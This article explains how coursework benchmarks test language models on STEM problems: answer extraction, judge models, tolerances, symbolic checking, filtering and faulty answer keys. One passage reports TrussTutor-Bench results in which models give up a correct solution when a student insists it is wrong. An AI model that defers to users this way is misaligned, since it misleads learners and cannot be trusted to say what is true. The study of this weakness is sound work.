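# Testing Language Models on STEM Coursework: How Benchmark Design Reveals or Hides Weaknesses

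## What a coursework benchmark measures

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types) and to decide what to improve next. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 283 benchmarks by what they test, such as grammar, law or safety.

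A coursework benchmark tests a model on problems from university homework sheets, exams and textbooks, in subjects such as circuit analysis, statics, thermodynamics and physics. Each problem has an answer that someone can check, often a number with a unit. The headline score is usually the percentage of problems that the model gets right.

### One problem from statement to score

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains its data using a typical three-part problem from a first course on circuits, in which students find the current through a resistor, the voltage across it and the power it absorbs. Suppose a 12-volt source drives a current through a 4-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in series, and the problem is about the 2-ohm resistor. Resistances in series add, so the total is 6 ohms, and Ohm's law (current equals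 voltage divided by resistance) gives a current of 12/6 = 2 amperes. The voltage across the 2-ohm resistor is then 2 × 2 = 4 volts. Power is voltage times current, so the resistor absorbs 4 × 2 = 8 watts.

That working, written out in full as an instructor would write it, is the *reference solution*, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A *final-answer summary* lists only the results, here "2 A; 4 V; 8 W". Chen and colleagues stored both for every problem because a short list of results makes a marking model less likely to overlook part of a multi-part question.

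Researchers first send the problem statement to the model under test, the *solver*. It usually replies with a mixture of prose and equations, with the three values somewhere near the end, and the researchers then extract those values. Extraction involves no physics, but it can go wrong. For example, a program that takes the last number in the text will find 8 if the solver stopped at the power, but 2 if the solver added a closing remark about the 2-ohm resistor.

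The next step is to compare the answer with the reference. A short program can do this for plain numbers, and exact matching is still the usual method. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found it in 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 that they reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*. But exact matching can reject correct answers, since 8 W and 8,000 mW are the same power but different strings of characters. Researchers therefore often use another language model, the *judge*, to make the comparison. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as verdict = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer and c the candidate answer. A judge can be much more accurate than fixed rules. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on responses with numerical answers. A widely used rule-based program gave the right verdict 85.60% of the time,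 and the language model Qwen3-32B did so 97.60% of the time.

Judges make two kinds of mistakes. A *false negative* is a correct response marked as wrong, as when the solver gives 8,000 mW and the judge rejects it. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, treated 0.005 W as an arithmetic error because the official solution had 5 mW. A *false positive* is a wrong response marked as correct. Suppose the solver multiplies the current by the full 12 volts and reports 24 W, which is the power that the source delivers to both resistors together. The current and the voltage are right and the working looks competent, so a lenient judge may mark the response as correct.

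If the judge catches the slip, the response's score depends on the counting rule. *Question accuracy* is the share of problems on which every requested quantity is correct, so the response scores zero. *Variable accuracy* is the share of correct quantities within each problem, averaged over all problems, so the same response scores two thirds. The choice can move a headline figure by several points. In *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested scored 59.69% on question accuracy and 66.04% on variable accuracy.

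Some faulty responses are marked correct even when the final answers are compared perfectly. The power in a resistor is also i²R, the square of the current times the resistance. A solver that misremembers this as iR² will compute 2 × 2² = 8 and receive full marks, because the current and the resistance are both 2 in this problem. This is an *unsupported correct answer*, a correct final answer that the displayed derivation does not justify. Replacing the 4-ohm resistor with a 10-ohm one exposes the error, because the current falls to 1 ampere and the correct power is 2 watts, but the faulty formula gives 4.

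### Why researchers turned to coursework

Older tests became too easy. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by people with doctorates, appeared in November 2023. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, compared with 70% for human experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. When scores are that high, few questions are left that can separate a good model from a better one. Multiple-choice tests have also always let a solver guess the answer, or find it by ruling out implausible options, without deriving it.

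Researchers began testing models on university material before scores came near that ceiling. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued in *SCIBENCH* that existing science tests either covered only school subjects or required little more than basic arithmetic. They collected 789 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and another 103 from midterm and final exams. The model had to produce its own answer. To allow automatic marking, the textbook set contains only problems whose answer is a single number, which the researchers converted to a decimal with three places (√2/π becomes 0.450). They moved any power of ten into the unit, so a length of 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m has the answer 2.2 and the unit 10⁻³¹ m.

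The best configuration reached 43.22% on the textbook problems that needed no figure, and the smallest model in the comparison, LLaMA-2-7B, scored about 1%. These scores date from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they don't indicate what models can do in 2026.

One worked example from the same paper remains more useful. The problem is to calculate the ratio of the energy that a body at 298 kelvin radiates at a blue wavelength, 450 nanometres, to the energy it radiates at a red one, 700 nanometres. The correct ratio is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it chose the right formula but made an arithmetic error and got 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. When it could write a Python program for the calculation instead, it put a wavelength in the numerator that belonged in the denominator and got 3.95 × 10³³. Both answers score zero, even though the errors have different causes and the first answer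 is off by a factor of about two while the second is off by 49 orders of magnitude.

Coursework comes with an instructor's solution, which helps in tracing errors like these. Gao and colleagues also argue for using material that instructors have used repeatedly, because questions newly written for a benchmark can contain mistakes and ambiguities that years of teaching tend to filter out. They add that the explanations in many exam-based datasets only justify an answer after the fact, whereas a good worked solution shows how to reach it.

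A course syllabus also orders topics roughly by difficulty. The circuit problems of Chen and colleagues fall into six topics that follow the chapters of a textbook, from basic quantities such as current and power to frequency response. If a model does well on the early chapters and badly on the later ones, a teacher can identify the topics it fails on.

However, material that has been in use for years has also had years to reach the web, and from there the text on which developers train their models. Ni and colleagues count inflated scores from leaked test data among the three main faults of current benchmarks. Two defensible approaches to collecting problems conflict here: Wang and colleagues tried to exclude problems that were easy to find online, while Gao and colleagues collected theirs from public course pages and relied on the vetting that comes with classroom use.

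Course problems were also written for human students. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A score on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers.

### Solving, marking and checking

So far the model under test has been the solver. Language models also mark work, and they can do it with or without an answer key. A model that must decide whether a solution is correct without being given the answer is a *verifier*. On the resistor problem the three jobs look like this:

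| Job | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Solving (solver) | The problem | Derive 2 A, 4 V and 8 W |
| Marking (judge) | The problem, a response and the reference | Notice that 24 W differs from 8 W |
| Checking (verifier) | The problem and a response | Find out that 24 W is wrong with nothing to compare it to |

A judge can reject the 24 W response without understanding circuits, but a verifier has to solve the circuit again or find the line where the calculation first uses the wrong voltage.

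Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps models judge responses by having the same models judge the same responses with and without it. Their test set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response as labelled by human annotators, so random guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict in 95.80% of cases with the reference answer and in 78.90% without it. Eleven of the twelve models tested scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower without the reference. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored about 44% either way and apparently could not use the reference. The exact scores will not carry over to coursework, because the questions cover general, logical and mathematical reasoning and stronger models have since appeared. The reason for the gap still applies, since checking whether a response matches a reference is easier than working out whether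 it is correct.

Marking solutions is also a different skill from solving problems. Given the official solution, GPT-4o correctly assessed the final answer for 84.10% of the student solutions in the circuit homework data. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a different benchmark of circuit problems, the model's own numerical answers were right only about 48% of the time. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is loose, but treating the 84% as a measure of skill at circuit analysis would still badly overestimate the model.

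Judges and verifiers also tend to go wrong in different ways. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), drawing partly on earlier work, describes judging without a reference answer as prone to crediting wrong answers, and judging with one as subject to the reference's shortcomings. If an instructor's answer key listed 24 W by mistake, a judge that followed it would mark every correct answer wrong.

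A model that can solve a problem may still reject a correct solution to it when a student objects, and a benchmark that scores only solving would miss this weakness. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, 2026) tested thirteen models on trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that students analyse in statics. In one part of the test, a student insists that a correct solution is wrong, on a problem the model has already solved. The best model then turned against the correct solution in 1.6% of cases, and the worst in 50.0%. These figures reflect deference to the student as well as skill in checking.

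### The model's share of a score and the test's share

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test score supports the claim people want to make with it. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to language models by separating four things: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that researchers draw from the result. For example, a benchmark might use accuracy (the metric) on textbook problems (the task) to measure skill at circuit analysis (the phenomenon), and researchers might then claim that a model is good enough to tutor first-year students. Each step can fail separately. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

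A little arithmetic shows how far the marking alone can shift a score. Let *a* be the true share of correct responses, *n* the share of correct responses that the judge wrongly fails, and *f* the share of wrong responses that it wrongly passes. Then

measured score = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A judge with *n* = 5% and *f* = 10%, rates chosen only for illustration, would give a score of 27% to a solver that is right 20% of the time and just under 91% to one that is right 95% of the time. A solver that is right 60% of the time would score 61%. The marking would look accurate because the errors nearly offset each other, but 7 in every 100 verdicts would be wrong. A flawless solver would score only 95%, and someone looking only at the leaderboard might conclude that the last few problems were very hard.

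Marking is only one part of a benchmark's design that can affect the score. A high score may reflect sound physics reasoning, or a published solution in the model's training data. A low score may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, or from a circuit diagram that the researchers left out of the prompt. Readers can't distinguish these causes from the percentage alone, so they need to ask how much of any coursework benchmark score comes from the model and how much from the test.

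## How course problems are selected, rewritten and sorted into categories

When benchmark builders choose which course problems to keep and how to word them, they partly determine whether the test will reveal or hide a model's weaknesses.

### Finding problems that come with solutions

Benchmark builders look for problems that already have worked solutions. For CFE-Bench, the benchmark in *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao and colleagues took exams, quizzes and homework sets from public course pages. Six instructors approved the release of their material and verified the problems and reference solutions. The researchers standardized notation and units and removed duplicates, using a language model to help find similar problems. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, then spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality control, or about two hours for each problem kept.

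The finished set has 449 problems: 305 are text only, and 144 include an image such as a circuit diagram or a plot. It covers more than 20 subjects, but physics (173 problems) and mathematics (110) make up 63% of it, and electrical engineering contributes only 44. An engineering department would therefore need more than the overall score to judge how a model would do on its own courses.

Other benchmark builders cared more about using recent or private material. For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence searched the web for phrases such as "Spring 2025" together with "course" and "solutions" to find problems newer than most of the models under test. After some filtering, they had 41 questions. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (Kumar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 175 problems from graduate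 courses at the team's own institution, Columbia University, because most digital textbooks lack ready solutions and raise copyright problems. Stochastic modelling is the mathematics of systems with randomness, such as queues and warehouses. For the benchmark in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026), professors at the University of Bologna wrote 1,500 new questions, which can't have leaked but also haven't been tried out in a class.

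### What the filters take out

A raw problem sheet contains a lot that a program can't mark, and some things that it could mark but that builders don't want. The usual filters are these:

| Builders remove | Because | The score then leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | There is no single result to compare | Whether the model can justify a general claim |
| Open design questions | Several answers are defensible | Choosing and defending assumptions |
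| Laboratory work | The model can't run a physical experiment | Measurement and judging real data |
| Problems that need a figure (text-only sets) | The model receives no image | Reading diagrams |
| Problems solvable without their figure (image sets) | They don't test the use of the image | Little, if the text-only set has similar problems |
| Very easy or very famous problems | Almost every model solves them | Routine coursework |

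The figure filter needs the most care because some problems include a figure that a solver doesn't need. For example, a problem might show a drawing of a 4-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in series when the text already gives both values and says they are in series. Gao and colleagues excluded such problems from the image set, along with problems on which a model could answer every intermediate sub-question without the image.

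Filtering can remove a large part of the source material. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how PhysicsWallah, an Indian tutoring company, cleaned a bank of 1.78 million exam questions to train a model. The company discarded about 24% of the questions because they contained images, had formulas that would not typeset, were classified as incomplete by a language model, or fell outside its subjects. Benchmark builders face the same defects in their source questions.

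Kumar and colleagues removed an even larger share of problems for a different reason. They kept proofs, which a language model graded from 0 to 100, but dropped "classic" results such as the backwards martingale convergence theorem, a standard theorem of probability. A quick test had shown that models handle these very well, probably because solutions are widely available online. Only 71 of the 175 problems remained. Dropping the classics makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it distorts a prediction of course grades because real students do get asked to prove them.

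Benchmark builders disagree most about multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues excluded them, while Raimondi and colleagues used nothing else. Raimondi and colleagues argue that a program can mark a chosen option the same way every time, without interpreting a formula or relying on a judge, and that well-chosen wrong options can target specific misconceptions. For example, they ask what the singular values of a matrix A are, meaning the numbers that describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors. The correct option is the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. The two wrong options are the eigenvalues themselves and their absolute values, and students often pick one of them.

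The same question also shows the weakness of the format. The eigenvalues of AᵀA are never negative, so they equal their absolute values and the two wrong options are the same answer. Since only one option can be correct, a solver that notices this can choose the third without knowing what a singular value is.

Guessing also raises scores. With three options, a solver that knows nothing averages 33%. If a solver either knows an answer or guesses at random, the lowest score in the study, 70.4%, corresponds to knowing about 56% of the answers, and the highest, 90.9%, to knowing about 86%. Benchmark builders can reduce this effect while keeping the format. The FlagEval team combined the yes/no parts of a problem into one question, so that a lucky guess on one part no longer earned a mark.

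### Keeping only what current models fail

Some builders also require that current models fail a problem before they include it. *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 211 problems that students in a Harvard graduate course in applied mathematics wrote as part of their assignments. Each week, every student had to design at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve. Students typed drafts into a shared spreadsheet, pressed a button to test the model on them, and made the problem harder if the model solved it. They also had to supply a solution and a numerical check of it, and other students verified both.

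The students soon learned what makes models fail. One trick was to disguise a familiar equation. The Fisher–KPP equation, which describes how a population spreads while it grows, has well-known solutions. Rewriting it from the point of view of a moving observer adds one term and changes nothing essential, but models often failed to recognise the result. Another trick was to add a complicated term that equals zero for the correct solution. That solution still satisfies the altered equation, but the extra term led models to search for a different one. An instructor who wanted to teach the method would have little reason to set such a problem.

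Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the students had targeted, scored 8.5% on the finished set. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 4.2% and 7.4%, so the problems were not hard only because of quirks in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models that reason at length before they answer were already available and did far better: o1 scored 45.1%, o3 52.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking 60.1%.

Researchers in condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids, used a similar spreadsheet for 50 research-level problems. In *CMT-Benchmark*, Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) describe how authors revised a problem until four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) all failed it, after which another expert reviewed it. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, scored 30% in October 2025, and the average was 11.4%. By September 2026 GPT-5.6-Sol, working with tools, scored 61.0% on the same problems, according to Ansari, Sun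 and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

Milder filters also become outdated. The FlagEval team removed only the questions that almost all of its models could solve. When Gemini 3 Pro appeared, it solved most of the text problems in a first trial, although some of them had been on the web for months by then. The team stopped updating the text part of the evaluation.

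Selecting problems that a model fails keeps a benchmark hard, but the scores no longer indicate how well a model would do on an ordinary course. If the filter model solves 80 of a course's 100 problems, the benchmark keeps the other 20. A newer model that solves 12 of those, and everything the older one solved, scores 60% on the benchmark and 92% on the course. Readers can't calculate the course score from the benchmark score without knowing how many problems the builders discarded. In HARDMath2, students also rewrote problems to make them harder, so there is no original course set to use for comparison.

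### Making a problem self-contained

Students who attend a lecture know which sign convention the lecturer uses and what "the charge" refers to in an exercise, but a model given only the exercise does not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, where they built QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. They wrote some problems from scratch and adapted others from textbooks and course material. The original problems often omitted necessary assumptions, left conventions implicit or were unclear about which quantity to find.

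One of their finished problems concerns the *propagator* of a field with mass, a function that relates the values of the field at two points in space and time. In a lecture course the exercise could be as short as this:

> Find the momentum-space propagator of a vector field of mass *m*.

Physicists combine time and space into a single "distance" using one of two opposite sign conventions. Depending on the choice, a correct answer is either

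−i/(p² + m²) · (η^νρ + p^ν p^ρ/m²)  or  −i/(p² − m²) · (η^νρ − p^ν p^ρ/m²),

where p is the momentum and η is the table of signs that encodes the convention. Some authors also leave the factor i out of the definition. A judge with only the first formula in front of it could easily fail a solver that gave the second.

The QFT-Bench version closes these gaps. It gives the action, the expression that defines the theory, and the signs as (−1, +1, +1, +1), with time first. It defines the propagator by an equation, which settles the factors of i and 2π, and sets to zero a vanishingly small quantity that many textbooks keep in the denominator. With these details, only the first formula fits, and the physics is as hard as before.

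The researchers found many of the gaps by giving draft problems to Claude Sonnet 5 and reading its responses. After reading the responses to a problem about how certain quantities change along a closed path, for example, they specified the path, its direction and the order in which to list the quantities. The Harvard students encountered a simpler version of the same difficulty. If a problem asks for an expansion of √(1 + x) for small x without specifying how many terms to include, 1 + x/2 and 1 + x/2 − x²/8 are both correct.

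Each convention that a problem spells out is also one more instruction to follow. On one problem, Kimi K3 correctly derived a charge as the problem defined it, then rescaled the result to the more usual definition and lost the mark. The grading was fair because the problem was clear, but the lost mark reflects attention to the wording more than knowledge of physics.

Liu and colleagues used a model to find unclear problems and did not require it to fail the clear ones. Twelve models scored above 95% on the resulting benchmark. GPT-5 scored 92.0%, compared with 30% on CMT-Benchmark. The two benchmarks cover different fields, and some of the condensed matter problems may be harder. Still, an advanced subject was evidently not enough to make a test difficult for GPT-5 when the builders worded the problems carefully and did not choose them because models failed them.

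### Expert review and wrong answer keys

Reviewers also have to confirm that the official answer is right. In CFE-Bench, annotators recorded whether each problem was trivial, whether the requested answer was well defined and whether the solution steps were correct. This work is slow, so many benchmark builders use models to decide what experts should check.

The simplest way to find wrong answer keys is to look for those that hardly any model agrees with. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave four statistics exams to 15 models and rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key. They found that two of the 25 keys (8%) in a 2011 high-school exam were wrong, including one that listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. They found no errors in the 48 multiple-choice questions in two other exams. These are minimum figures, because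 this check misses a wrong key if two or more models agree with it.

Raimondi and colleagues used a more refined version with eight models. For each question they computed the error rate, the share of models whose answer differed from the key, and the *wrong-answer consensus*, the share of those models that chose the same option. If the key is (a) and two models answer (a), five answer (b) and one answers (c), the error rate is 6/8 = 75% and the consensus is 5/6 = 83%. Wrong answers to a hard question tend to be spread over several options, so agreement on one of them is a reason to suspect the key or the wording.

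They then calculated how likely so many errors would be at each model's usual accuracy. If all eight models were right 85% of the time, six or more would get the same question wrong about once in 4,000 questions. This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. They are not, because models are trained on similar text and can repeat the same misconception, so the authors reviewed every flagged question by hand before correcting or removing it.

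In a large question bank, it is hard to separate wrong answer keys from questions that are too hard for the model. Rastogi and colleagues noticed that some official keys in the PhysicsWallah bank were wrong or inconsistent. They had a model solve each question up to 21 times in three rounds and kept the question if any attempt matched the key. About 8% of the questions never matched, but these include both wrong keys and hard questions, so 8% is not the share of wrong keys. The method can also accept wrong keys, because even 16 random guesses on a four-option question would include any given option 99% of the time.

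Some errors are systematic. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to direct expert reviewers to suspect questions in nine benchmarks. It reports that many answer keys in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear. Calculated that way, a $1,000 machine that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $800 after two years. The correct figure is $810, because the second year's loss is 10% of $900.

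The most thorough check is to have specialists rework the problem. Ansari and colleagues recruited physics faculty and graduate researchers to audit six physics benchmarks. One of these, UGPhysics, consists of undergraduate exercises and is the closest to ordinary coursework. From a sample of 100 of its questions, the experts examined 22 that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. In 18, the problem or its reference answer was defective; in three, the marking program had rejected a correct answer; and in one, the model had made a mistake. Because the experts examined only questions the model seemed to fail, 18 of 22 is not an error rate for UGPhysics. The defective questions make up 18% of the whole sample, and there may be more among those the experts did not examine.

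This is evidence that existing teaching material contains errors, although copying and conversion may have introduced some of the defects. The audit did not cover CFE-Bench, so it doesn't show how much of the 40% that the best model missed there is due to faulty problems.

On CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired 29 of the 50 problems and excluded one. Typical repairs in the audit added a missing boundary condition or stated a convention. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The researchers used the same judge before and after, so flaws in the original problems and reference answers, rather than the model or the marking, account for nearly all of the 26-point difference.

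The way the problems were chosen probably contributed. A problem with a wrong answer key almost always passes a filter that keeps only problems models fail, because a model that solves it correctly still gets marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 drafts have wrong keys and current models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 190 sound problems and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty problems from 5% to about 21%. Benchmark builders who select problems this way therefore need more expert review than others, and CMT-Benchmark's single reviewer per problem was evidently not enough.

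### Sorting the problems

A single score can't show where a model is weak, so benchmark builders divide their problems into groups. They most commonly group them by syllabus topic, as Chen and colleagues did with six circuit topics. On HARDMath2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 77.8% on boundary layers (thin regions where a solution changes abruptly) and 45.0% on nonlinear partial differential equations. However, Roggeveen and colleagues point out that the problem types students could customise most were also the hardest for models, so the gap may be due as much to the room each topic left for tricks as to the mathematics itself.

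Topic labels are also coarse. A problem in quantum field theory may draw on several areas, but Liu and colleagues assigned each problem to its main area. A model that fails a problem filed under renormalization may therefore have made its mistake in another area. Some of their groups have only six problems, so one answer changes the group's score by about 17 percentage points.

Sorting questions by level shows how far up the curriculum a model can go only if the questions at each level are equally complete. McGee and colleagues used statistics exams ranging from high school to the first year of a doctorate, and the scores don't fall steadily with level. Nine of the 15 models did better on the introductory college exam than on the high-school one. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 80.0% on the college exam and 68.0% on the high-school exam. Part of the reason is that seven of the 28 high-school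 questions rely on a result from an earlier question. The researchers presented each question alone, which made those seven unanswerable.

Sorting problems by answer type is mainly a way to check the test itself. CFE-Bench labels each requested quantity as a number, a formula or something else, and CMT-Benchmark distinguishes numbers, multiple-choice answers, algebraic expressions and expressions in which the order of multiplication matters. If a model does well on numbers and badly on formulas from the same topic, the first thing to check is whether the marking recognises equivalent formulas. If it does, the model may have trouble with symbolic work that it can avoid in numerical problems by substituting numbers early.

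Kumar and colleagues sorted their problems into three categories, from theory to application: probability theory, stochastic processes (random quantities that develop over time), and stochastic modelling, which applies both to real systems. A typical problem in the first category is to prove a result about the largest of many random numbers. A typical problem in the last is to work out how often, in the long run, a shop will have at least a given amount in stock if it restocks to a fixed level whenever its inventory falls below a threshold.

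All six models in the study scored lowest on the modelling problems. Llama 3.3 70B scored 78 points out of 100 on probability but only 58 on modelling, while the strongest model, o3-mini, scored 97 and 93. This pattern suggests that weaker models lose more when they have to apply the theory, and sorting the problems by topic alone would not have revealed it. The authors suspect that the modelling problems are harder because they are more open-ended. But there are only 11 of them, and each requires a solver both to translate a description into mathematics and to carry out the calculation, so the group score doesn't distinguish translation errors from calculation errors.

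## Reference solutions, short final answers and the marking of responses

Even when a problem is clear and its answer key is correct, the score can be wrong if the marking rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. Benchmark builders mark responses in four main ways. A program can compare numbers within a tolerance, or test whether two formulas are algebraically equivalent. A judge can compare the response with the instructor's full reference solution, or with a short list of answers labelled by type, such as number or formula. Many benchmarks combine these methods.

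### How close a number has to be

Two people who solve a problem correctly may report slightly different numbers, because they round at different points or use different values for a constant. Marking rules therefore usually accept an answer if its relative difference from the reference is small:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ tolerance.

If the reference answer is 8 W and the tolerance is 1%, any answer from 7.92 W to 8.08 W passes. When a result is proportional to gravitational acceleration, using 9.8 m/s² instead of 9.81 changes it by 0.1%, which is within the tolerance. Using 10 m/s² changes it by 1.9%, so the answer fails, though some instructors would allow it.

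The difference has to be relative because physical quantities vary so much in size. One of GPT-4's answers to the SCIBENCH radiation problem was about twice the correct ratio, but both numbers were so small that a rule accepting anything within 0.01 of the reference would have passed it. Graders need a separate rule when the reference is zero, because the relative difference is then undefined. In one CFE-Bench problem, for example, the correct current through a short circuit is zero at all times.

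*PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from the qualifying exams that doctoral students in physics take before they begin research. The 2026 revision has 1,034 problems. The marking accepts an answer within 1% of the reference, or one that equals the reference after rounding to the same number of significant figures. The second rule can be much looser. If the reference is 0.3, an answer of 0.34 rounds to 0.3 and passes, although it is 13% too high.

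A tolerance does not make up for a carelessly prepared answer key. One reference answer in the benchmark gave the maximum voltage of a cylindrical capacitor as 9.2 × 10³ V, but a recalculation gave 9.1 × 10³ V. The two values differ by 1.1%, so a correct response would have narrowly failed. The main audit, which AI models carried out under written rules, corrected reference answers in 245 of the 1,034 problems.

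A tolerance can also hide a mistake. Another problem in the set concerns a magnetised iron rod bent into a ring with a narrow gap. The magnetic field in the middle of the gap is μ₀M(1 − w/2R), where M is the magnetisation, w the width of the gap and R the radius of the rod. If the problem gave numbers that made w/2R equal to 0.005, a solver that ignored the gap and answered μ₀M would be 0.5% off and would pass. Because the required answer is a formula, a marker can see that the term is missing.

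### Formulas that look different but are equal

Formulas make up 60.5% of the reference answers in PHYSICS, and a program can't mark them by comparing characters. In one QFT-Bench problem the reference is 1 − 3(2λ − 1)², but a solver may well write the equivalent −12λ² + 12λ − 2. A computer algebra system, which manipulates symbols as well as numbers, can confirm that the two are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to zero. Liu and colleagues use SymPy, a popular free system of this kind.

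Another option is to evaluate both formulas at the same inputs. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)*, do this for 57 problems that range from undergraduate exercises to research. The solver has to write its final answer as a Python function with prescribed inputs. In one example, a photon of energy E bounces off a resting electron of mass m at an angle θ, and the solver must find the photon's new angular frequency:

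ω = 1 / [ħ/E + (ħ/mc²)(1 − cos θ)].

The marking program runs the solver's function and the expert's on several sets of values and checks whether the outputs match within a tolerance. It uses several sets because a wrong formula can give the right value for one set by coincidence, as iR² did in the resistor problem. Code that crashes or runs for more than 30 seconds counts as wrong, so the score also depends a little on programming skill.

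Algebraic and numerical checks both work best when the two answers use the same symbols and the symbols are independent of each other. Correct answers in physics often break those conditions. The examples below are mostly adapted from problems and responses in QFT-Bench:

| Reference | Equally correct response | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 8λ²(t² + u²) | 8λ²(t² + (s + t)²) | For massless particles, s + t + u = 0 |
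| g²/M² | 4√2 G | G is another standard constant, defined through g and the particle mass M |
| (2N + 3)g³/(4π)² | (2N + 3)g³/16π² + O(g⁵, λg³) | The O(…) term only says that smaller terms follow |
| aᵢbᵢ | aⱼbⱼ | The letter under a repeated index has no meaning |

Chung and colleagues list cases that are harder to mark. Two integrals may describe the same physics even though they differ by a term that vanishes at the boundary. A curved spacetime can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, each with its own formula. They therefore left out every problem whose final answer contains a tensor, a derivative, an integral or a spacetime geometry, although such objects may appear in the working. Because of this marking method, TPBench doesn't test whether a model can give, say, a correct differential equation as its final answer.

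Liu and colleagues kept such problems and added a second stage. SymPy first compares the final answer with the reference. If it can't confirm a match, the response goes to a judge, Claude Opus 5. The scores before and after the judge are far apart:

| Model | Confirmed by SymPy | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.0% | 98.7% |
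| Kimi K3 | 64.0% | 94.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.0% | 74.7% |

On the 75 problems, the judge accepted 20 answers from Opus 5.5 that SymPy had not confirmed, and 14 from Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On the symbolic check alone, the scores of these two models would differ by eight points. Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick would seem equally good on that check, though their final scores are 20 points apart. A purely symbolic score on these problems evidently depends a great deal on how a model writes its answers.

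More than a quarter of Opus 5.5's marks depend on the judge's decision. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges tended to accept answers from stronger models even when the answers were wrong. The strongest models in QFT-Bench gain the most from the judge, which could be because their answers are usually right or because the judge is lenient towards them.

### Full solutions or short answers

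A judge that sees the instructor's whole derivation can still grade unreliably. Chung and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read the expert's solution next to each response and award a grade from A to D. Nearly one in five of the responses with an A failed the numerical check. The researchers attributed this mainly to GPT-4o's inability to tell whether two complicated expressions were equivalent. Some of these responses may also have contained correct physics and faulty code. GPT-4o's grades matched human grading reasonably well on undergraduate problems but were unreliable on the hardest ones.

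Gao and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and reduced what the judge sees. Their *variable-based* marking, used in CFE-Bench, starts with a record for every quantity that a problem requests. One of their examples is a mechanics problem. A heavy block of mass M slides towards a small stationary puck of mass m, with a wall at a distance L beyond the puck. The puck bounces back and forth between the wall and the block, with no loss of energy, until it has turned the block around. The task is to find how close the block gets to the wall. The annotators' record reads, in essence:

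| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | x |
| Description | Minimum distance between the block and the wall, as a formula |
| Type | Formula (the alternatives are "numeric" and "other") |
| Value | L√(m/M) |

If the block is 10,000 times as heavy as the puck, it therefore stops at a hundredth of the original distance.

Marking then takes two steps. In the extraction step, the judge, a small GPT model, receives the question, the response and every field of the record except the value. It returns one entry for each quantity, in order, and writes "null" where the response gives no answer. In the comparison step, the same model receives the extracted entry and the reference value, without the derivation, and checks whether the two are equivalent. It is instructed to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and also 1 m and 100 cm. If a problem has several quantities, a response counts as correct only when all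 of them match.

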